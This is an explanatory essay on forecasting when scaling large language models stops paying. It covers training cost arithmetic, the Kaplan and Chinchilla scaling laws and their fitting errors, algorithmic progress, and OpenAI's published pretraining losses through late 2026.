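# Forecasting when scaling language models stops paying, and how to weigh experts who disagree

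## What would it mean for scaling to become uneconomic?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software generates writing by picking a probable piece, adding it to the passage and running the model again. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more text with more computing power. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and they have become very expensive to make. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that training costs rise roughly fivefold each year.

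Scaling becomes uneconomic when a further step would still improve the models, but by too little to repay its cost. Forecasting that point requires knowing what a step consists of, what improvement it brings and who pays for it.

### Training and using a model

A token is a piece of text, either a whole word or part of one. The dataset for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) held about 16 billion words, which came to about 23 billion tokens. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that the program multiplies and adds to turn a passage into probabilities for the next token. In training, the model predicts the next token of a real text. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Large models repeat this for trillions of tokens.

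Loss measures how well the training has worked. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, averaged over all the tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.8 to about 45 per cent. Some sources call this quantity log-perplexity.

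This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further, notably by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an answer or action succeeds, which makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that pretraining creates a model's abilities and the later techniques draw them out. He calls this picture simplified but informative.

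Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. More inference compute can also improve answers, because the model can write out a long chain of reasoning first or attempt the same problem many times.

### The cost rule and the scaling law

Compute, in this field, is an amount of arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues derive the usual estimate of how much of it training needs. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N operations, and training on D tokens costs

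C ≈ 6ND

in all. A token at inference costs only the 2N, because nothing has to be adjusted.

What that arithmetic buys is the subject of the scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because human text is partly unpredictable even to a reader who knows everything about how people write. Scaling cannot reduce E, so it is called the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a model's limited size, which keeps it from matching the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The third is the penalty for limited training, since the model has seen only D tokens and taken a limited number of training steps. A and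 B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss. Nobody knows E exactly, and Pachocki concedes that OpenAI does not know how inherently unpredictable its own test data is.

Because the penalties are added together, a developer who enlarges the model without adding text soon gains very little, as the third term stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in about equal proportion. To test this, they used the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla's training used 1.4 trillion tokens and, by the cost rule, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

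The formula implies diminishing returns. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, doubling both N and D quadruples the compute and removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. The next doubling quadruples the compute again but removes only about a fifth of what remains. At a constant price per FLOP, a unit of improvement therefore costs about five times as much at each step as at the one before. Published graphs tend to obscure this. *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay by Toby Ord published by Forethought, points out that the famous plots from Kaplan and colleagues have logarithmic axes, which make steeply diminishing returns look like a steady fall in loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' own fit for compute, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

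None of this is an economic argument yet, because the formula contains no prices. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) interprets the formula's compute variable as an abstract count of work that omits most details of how the work is done, and notes that progress has remained economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. Whether an improvement that costs five times as much is worth paying for depends on what people can do with it.

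### Three limits that go by one name

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that a large new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had missed its targets, and that other leading companies were also seeing diminishing returns. In response, the economist Scott Sumner wrote in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* that someone who has fully absorbed ten good economics books will not know ten times as much after reading a hundred more. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed in a reply below the article but said everyone in the field already knew this: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers, Gwern added, had measured the decline and were designing their models around it. On this view, "diminishing returns" is news only if a model turns out worse than the fitted scaling law implies. Gwern's note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* gives the same definition.

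Gwern then listed possible explanations for the reports. The training run might have failed. The model might have finished training but predicted text less well than expected. Data-centre constraints might have limited its compute to perhaps ten times GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations had increased compute a hundredfold. The model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on benchmarks, or do better on benchmarks without seeming much better to users. A newspaper could report any of these as "scaling has hit a wall", though they would lead to quite different forecasts.

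A physical limit, such as a lack of data-centre capacity, means that the chips, electricity or text needed for the next step do not exist at any price. Purely physical limits are rare, because most shortages first appear as higher prices. For example, Gwern remarks that a company with a billion dollars could pay graduate students $20 an hour to write a thousand good words an hour. At that rate, the billion would buy about 70 billion tokens, or a twentieth of what Chinchilla was trained on. More text could still be written, but it would be too expensive to matter much at that scale, so the physical limit has become an economic one.

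A model that predicts text worse than the scaling law implies is evidence that the curve is bending, but it may also be evidence that the law was fitted poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes less accurate as the gap in compute widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted, so an apparent bend can come from the formula rather than the models. Flat benchmark scores at the expected loss are a different problem. The law covers only loss, so a model can match its prediction exactly without getting better at the things people want from it.

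Scaling has likely reached its economic limit when users are indifferent to further improvements, even though the scaling curve may still hold. Raffel compares this to aircraft. Airliners grew faster and larger for decades up to the Boeing 747, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Engineers could build supersonic airliners, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and noise, and airliners today still look much like the 747.

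| What stops the next step | Loss of the latest models | What would restart scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | On the fitted curve | More chips, power or text |
| Bend in the curve | Worse than the fitted curve | Better methods, or a corrected fit |
| Economic limit | On the fitted curve | Cheaper compute, better methods or more valuable uses |
| Safety or legal halt | On the fitted curve | Adequate safeguards, or a change in the rules |

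Measurements of loss can thus reveal a bend, but a forecaster has to look at prices, spending and stated reasons to distinguish between the other rows.

### The stopping rule

Scaling becomes uneconomic when the expected value of the next step up in scale no longer exceeds its extra cost. The value is what the new model would earn beyond what the old one would have gone on earning. The cost includes both the training run and the higher cost of running a larger model. Money already spent is irrelevant, so a company that has lost billions on earlier models may still be right to train another.

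Scaling can remain economic long after the typical run has stopped making a profit, because expected value averages over all outcomes, including rare large successes. Suppose a $15 billion run has a one in ten chance of producing a model worth $200 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected value is $20 billion, so a developer who can bear the risk should go ahead, even though nine in ten such runs would look like proof that scaling was finished.

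Raffel doubts the value of better models. Someone who wants a taco recipe gains nothing from a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics, and he suspects that models well below the frontier are already good enough for many tasks. That seems right for many everyday requests. But the rule depends on the total that all buyers would pay, and a few of them may have problems that only the next model can solve. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) formalizes this by giving every customer a minimum quality below which a model is useless to them. The gain from a better model then depends on how many more customers it satisfies.

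The limit also changes over time. Raffel cites a second Epoch AI estimate, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a run that does not pay today would need an eighth of the compute in two years for the same performance. A claim that scaling has stopped paying therefore applies to a particular date, and a forecast question should specify how long a pause must last before it counts.

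### Whose costs, and which compute

Scaling can become uneconomic at different scales for a single firm, the industry and society. If a training run costs a developer $10 billion and brings in $12 billion, of which $8 billion comes from customers who leave its rivals, the developer gains $2 billion. But the industry has spent $10 billion to collect only $4 billion more, so the run is uneconomic for the industry. Conversely, if rivals quickly copy whatever a firm learns from a large run, the firm may stop at a scale where the industry would still profit from going further. Hao and Merrill set these effects aside by assuming a monopoly. The calculation for society also includes what users gain beyond the price they pay, minus harms to other people; Raffel names energy use as one such harm. Since firms decide on training runs, spending data will reflect their calculation, even where it is a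 poor guide to whether the spending is worthwhile for everyone.

The kind of compute matters as much, because a developer pays for pretraining once and can spread that cost over every later use of the model, but pays for inference with every answer. By the operation counts above, a model's inference compute overtakes its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, about 4.2 trillion for a model like Chinchilla. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has reason to build a smaller model and train it on far more text than the formula gives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately exceed it to get models that are cheap to run. So if frontier models stop growing in parameters,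 that alone is not evidence that scaling has become uneconomic.

Reinforcement learning is also a one-off cost, but the formula describes only pretraining, so it omits the benefits of reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets OpenAI's published figures as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training improved the products. If he is right, pretraining could reach its economic limit while reinforcement learning is still well short of its own limit.

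With inference, the buyer can apply the stopping rule to each question separately. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* report a study of repeated sampling in which each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, and so in cost, raised the chance that at least one would succeed by about the same number of percentage points. For routine questions, further attempts soon stop being worth the money. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests an exception in which a $100,000 query could be cheap if it solves an open research problem that a $100 query cannot, though its author does not claim to know whether such thresholds exist.

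### Halts for safety or legal reasons

Developers may also stop scaling while the next step would still be profitable. Pachocki proposes that they agree on levels of pretraining loss that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he named no first limit and no date. A developer that stopped at such a level would be giving up a profitable run, so we could infer only that it had not yet reached the economic limit.

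An economic halt and a safety or legal halt would look alike in a chart of training spending. A question such as "Will the largest training run of 2029 be smaller than that of 2028?" would resolve yes in either case, so its probability mixes a judgement about markets with one about regulation and agreements between companies. The question can be made conditional on there being no safety or legal halt, or it can count such halts as a separate outcome with its own probability. A law that requires expensive testing before release belongs in the economic comparison because it adds to the cost of the next step, but a law that forbids the step does not. Companies' own explanations should be treated with some caution, since a firm whose next run no longer pays has a reason to call the decision a precaution.

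## How is a scaling curve fitted and extended?

Developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model twice, so they estimate its loss from much cheaper models. They choose a range of model sizes (N) and token counts (D), train a small model for each combination and record the final losses. They then use a program to find the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β closest to those losses. With these five constants, they can work out how to divide a far larger budget between parameters and tokens, and what loss to expect from it.

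The best division follows from the cost rule, C ≈ 6ND. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a slightly larger model would reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as the lost tokens would raise the data penalty. That happens when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Combining this with the compute rule shows that the optimal N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The reducible loss then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Most loss forecasts depend on this exponent and on E.

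### Three routes to the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how best to split compute between model size and training data in three ways. In the first, they trained models of 70 million to more than 10 billion parameters, each for four lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss. The size of that model grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

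They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the curve of loss against size is U-shaped. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took the size at its lowest point as optimal for that budget. This optimal size grew as the compute budget to the power 0.49.

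Finally, they fitted the formula to all the final losses. They measured error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a few odd runs don't dominate the result. This gave an exponent of 0.46 and an optimal size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, compared with 67 billion from the training curves.

The curves and valleys have the advantage of assuming no formula for the loss, but they mainly show how to allocate a budget. To predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger than any in the experiment, a forecaster needs the formula's constants, which turned out to be the weakest part of the paper.

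### How the first law went wrong

Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice two years earlier. They found that the optimal model size grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Several other large models released over the next two years trained on about the same amount of text.

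Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and this decay reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. The loss midway through such a run is higher than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own full decay, so small amounts of data look less useful than they are.

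This explanation was plausible, but it failed when others tested it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then corrected the set-up step by step, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for optimal model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
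|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Compute of the model's last layer included | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted figure was 0.88; they lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. Leaving the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, out of the compute count matters most in small models, where it understates the compute by up to about 90 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to train through it before they could learn efficiently, which inflated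 their apparent need for data. Because this put too many tokens at the small end of the curve, the optimal number of tokens seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the optimal model size seemed to grow faster.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are the parameters that represent each token as a list of numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated small models from Chinchilla's law and left out the embeddings too, they got an exponent of 0.78. This explanation overlaps with the finding about the last layer, since both concern parameters that make up a large share of the total only in small models.

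In mid-2026 Diogo Almeida, who was working on optimizing language models at OpenAI when the first law appeared, revived the learning-rate explanation in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a sensational Chinese account of the post, Almeida says the law was wrong because of a bug. Every model had the same budget of about 130 billion tokens, and its learning rate fell towards zero at the end, so the loss levelled off and more data seemed pointless. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) is more sober and reports that Almeida admits he missed the problem too and asks only for a corrective note on the original paper.

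Porian and colleagues' results count against this explanation of the split. In their reproduction, the best runs stopped before 10 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had decayed by less than 1.5 per cent. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Almeida has a point about the height of the curve, though, because decay lowered the loss substantially, even in the larger runs. A forecaster who fits runs without proper decay may get the split roughly right but will still project too high a loss.

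### An error in the correction

The law that replaced Kaplan and colleagues' also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. Without the raw data, they recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and very little data for their model size, then fitted the formula to the other 240.

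When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve published by Hoffmann and colleagues, E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.285 to 0.366, and the new curve fitted the data much better. The original paper had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of optimal model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

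The original team confirmed the cause. Their program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and with the numbers on that scale the optimizer stopped before finding the best constants. It stopped early again each time they refitted resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved and the intervals were far too narrow. The paper also introduced error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

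The correction strengthened the advice on how to split a budget. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also tested the original method under various perturbations and found the advice robust. But the published constants gave the wrong curve for projecting future losses, and the error went uncorrected for two years. Other such errors may be hard to find. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce their fits.

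### A worked projection

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, the balance condition gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to the real model's size and training data. The size penalty is then 0.080 and the data penalty 0.076, so the predicted loss is about 1.974.

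The same constants can be used to estimate how much compute the first law wasted. Gopher, which trained on only 300 billion tokens, has a predicted loss of 2.000. With a balanced split, a developer could have reached that loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

The exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, a cut of about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla's total loss of 1.974, three tenfold increases in compute lower it to 1.921, 1.886 and then 1.863. The third increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first and uses a hundred times as much additional compute.

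Besiroglu and colleagues give standard errors of 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. These errors are correlated, because a lower E makes more of the loss reducible, and a flatter curve can then fit the same data. The table below therefore shifts E, α and β together by one standard error, and adjusts the penalties so that all three versions of the corrected fit give the same loss at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the largest of the nine fixed budgets. At that point, the other two versions' slopes differ from the best fit's by less than 3 per cent, so the three would be hard to distinguish using the small runs.

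| Constants | E | Exponent for compute | Loss at Chinchilla's compute | Loss at 1,000 times that | Compute to reach 1.863 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, best fit | 1.817 | 0.178 | 1.974 | 1.863 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| E, α and β one standard error lower | 1.787 | 0.168 | 1.965 | 1.843 | 9 × 10^25 |
| E, α and β one standard error higher | 1.847 | 0.188 | 1.985 | 1.885 | 6 × 10^28 |
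| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 1.693 | 0.155 | 1.918 | 1.770 | 4 × 10^24 |

At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected versions differ by 0.042 in loss, nearly twice the reduction from the last tenfold increase in compute. The optimistic version reaches a loss of 1.863 with about a six-hundredth of the compute that the pessimistic one needs, because the pessimistic curve is almost flat by then. The original constants project a loss of 1.770, which is below the corrected value of E, so no amount of scaling could reach it if the corrected fit is right.

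The same problem occurs outside Chinchilla's data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of real training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extrapolated the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. Depending on the dataset, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But a better search does not always remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, two fits guaranteed to be within 1 per cent of the best still differed by a factor of about 75.

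These are the extremes of what the data permit, so a forecaster should not treat every curve between them as equally likely. Still, a projection from small runs needs a wide range around it, even when the curve fits those runs closely. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), two variants of the Chinchilla formula each explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit them, but one had three times the other's error in the farthest extrapolation.

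### What small runs leave open

Small runs barely constrain E because their losses are far above it. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the best fit still puts the loss about 0.40 above E, so the estimate of E depends on how the curve bends as the loss falls. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five runs they had excluded, E rose to 1.89, which would make the table's 1.863 unattainable. The reconstructed losses are accurate only to about 0.01 because the figure's colour scale had 256 shades. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no E, which implies that the loss would eventually fall to zero.

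E also depends on the dataset. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* relates it to the dataset's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. The value for Hoffmann and colleagues' dataset therefore cannot be used as the floor for OpenAI's published loss series, which uses different test data.

Estimating α and β separately requires runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the two penalties shrink together, and the fit cannot separate their contributions to the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested how well fits from runs at a single ratio predicted loss at other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained on average 78 per cent of the variation in loss, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula only 50 per cent. This matters for any forecast in which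 data grows more slowly than compute.

The exponent may also change at a scale that nobody has tested. Researchers call a curve with such a change a broken neural scaling law. In a simple version, the reducible loss is

K · C^−p · (1 + C/C_b)^−q

where K sets the height of the curve and C_b is the level of compute around which it bends. Well below C_b the bracket is close to 1 and the loss falls with exponent p. Well above it the exponent is p + q, so a negative q means that the curve flattens. Runs far below C_b contain almost no information about either C_b or q.

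Suppose the exponent in the worked example halves at around 10^25 FLOP. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the loss would then be about 1.883 instead of 1.863. That is a serious drop in returns, but 1.883 is still within one standard error of the loss predicted without a break. A single large model that does worse than predicted therefore cannot show that the curve has broken, at least when the prediction came from small runs. Detecting a break takes several runs on both sides of it, all using the same training methods.

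The data show mild signs of curvature. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal model size grew somewhat more slowly at their highest compute budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating it. Porian and colleagues saw some curvature in the loss, but a power law with a floor fitted it fairly well.

### Algorithmic progress

A fitted curve applies to one training recipe (a specific combination of model design, data mixture and optimizer settings). Developers change the recipe with almost every frontier model. With algorithmic progress, a new recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. In the formula, a recipe that is k times as efficient has the same effect as using k times the compute, provided that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale and the test text doesn't change.

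Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the required compute halves every eight months, which amounts to a factor of 2.8 a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. With the exponent of 0.178, a factor of 2.8 would remove about 17 per cent of the reducible loss each year without any growth in compute, while a factor of ten would remove about 34 per cent. After five years the two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 500 in effective compute. A rumour deserves less weight than a measured estimate, but companies keep their best methods secret, so estimates from public models may be too low.

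Recipes are often not equally efficient at every scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, might save about 10 per cent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters at 10^25. A developer who tested the method only on small models would underrate it. Someone who measured it after years of growth in compute would credit the algorithm with a gain that depended on the larger runs.

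The size of this distortion depends on how companies measure progress. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the apparent gain is about threefold. To hold scale constant, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so Davidson concludes that the bias is small.

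That seems reasonable for companies' internal figures, but comparisons over many years of growth in compute could contain much more of it. Some of the measured gains from algorithmic progress are really returns to scale. Larger runs are therefore more valuable than a curve for a fixed recipe implies, and a forecaster who assumes that algorithmic progress would continue unchanged if training runs stopped growing will overestimate it.

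Other methods help less as models grow. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the optimizer, the loss fell significantly in small runs but only marginally in larger ones. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that builds coding models, also reports that many changes that improved tiny models did not improve big ones.

Magic also claims that its recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models, whose parameters anyone can download. It says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. The advantage ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to maths problems. Magic could not test closed base models such as those behind Claude and Gemini. Instead, it cites publications on Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark,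 which it says indicate gains of only 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold over the older Kimi K2.

No outside group has replicated Magic's result. Magic chose the tests, and its code tests include its own codebase. It filtered out documents that overlapped with its training data, and it had another company, Fireworks, check the rival models' scores but not those of Magic's models. Magic also says that matching its largest model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million, compared with about $4 million for its own run. This claim is less well supported than the fiftyfold saving. Magic needed only its own measured curve to find the compute at which it matched DeepSeek's model, but the $100 million figure also depends on how DeepSeek's recipe would scale beyond the models DeepSeek has released.

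## Are frontier models still improving as the curve predicts?

In November 2024, the case for a plateau came mostly from anonymous employees of the leading companies. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May to expect Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Employees who used or tested Orion after training said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks but might be no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Three people told Reuters about delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4.

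Those accounts could mean that the curve had bent, but if Gwern was right that Orion had only about ten times GPT-4's compute, they are also consistent with the curve holding. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, the hundredfold increase in compute of earlier generations removes 56 per cent of the reducible loss. A further tenfold increase removes only about 15 per cent of the original amount. The second step would lower the loss by only about a quarter as much as the first, so employees hoping for another GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if the law held exactly.

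### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer service that July. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. The team behind GPT-4.5 preferred to judge its work by loss rather than benchmarks. According to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a write-up by Weights & Biases, which sells tools to model developers, the team thinks of pretraining as compression and reasoned that a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in it. The team could therefore have considered GPT-4.5 a success even though users found it underwhelming for its price.

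GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but GPT-5 probably used less. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of OpenAI's products are modifications of one another, built on a few base models, and that the company does not disclose which models derive from which. Its best guess is that the recent base models are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* concludes that OpenAI probably did not build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model, and adds that returns from pretraining seemed weaker than in the past.

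Prices also suggest that GPT-5 is much smaller than GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's price. Profit margins and better chips may explain part of that difference, but model size is the most likely reason for most of it. Pretraining compute is proportional to the parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. If GPT-5 used a tenth as many parameters per token as GPT-4.5 and trained on three times as many tokens, its pretraining would have taken 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's compute. Reinforcement learning would then have had to use more than twice as much compute as GPT-5's pretraining for the total to match GPT-4.5's.

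OpenAI had good reasons to choose a small base model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many long attempts, and a model a tenth of the size can generate ten times as many for the same money. A small model is also cheaper to run for customers. GPT-5 therefore shows where OpenAI thought extra spending would help most in 2025, but it provides very little evidence about whether a larger pretraining run would have reached its predicted loss.

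### OpenAI's published losses

Outsiders could only guess at the losses themselves until November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Its main chart plots the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of the training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot, so OpenAI tested every model on the same text. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress in pretraining.

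GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then changed little through GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. It has fallen since GPT-5.3, and thezvi describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap, with a further gap to an unreleased internal model. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

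| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The model with which OpenAI began to get major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

According to thezvi, GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. So OpenAI already had a clearly better base model in early 2025 but kept selling products built on weaker ones. A larger run still lowered the loss, so the flat stretch looks more like a commercial decision about model size than a failure of scaling.

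Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that the series confirms that pretraining kept improving and only became boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention. He is right about 2026, but his case for 2023 to 2025 depends heavily on GPT-4.5, because the base models behind most of OpenAI's other products had barely changed.

### The break in February 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the series within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit puts the break in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's internal model, so the steep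 second line does not depend on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

The slower figure, a fall of 0.022 a year, averages very uneven progress. It adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026, depending on when in 2022 the line starts. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, so the line combines an early drop with a long period in which most new base models barely improved.

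The faster figure is based on less than ten months of data. The chart also places models by release or evaluation date, which can be well after the work that improved them. If several years of research reached the public in a few releases, the true trend might be a sudden jump, and a line fitted to data that end soon after a jump is steep. Averaging over the whole period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the 0.76 model gives about 0.04 a year.

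Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take about five months at the fast rate, a little under two years at the average rate and about three years at the slow rate. The fast rate deserves some weight because several successive models support it, but treating it as an established trend would be a mistake.

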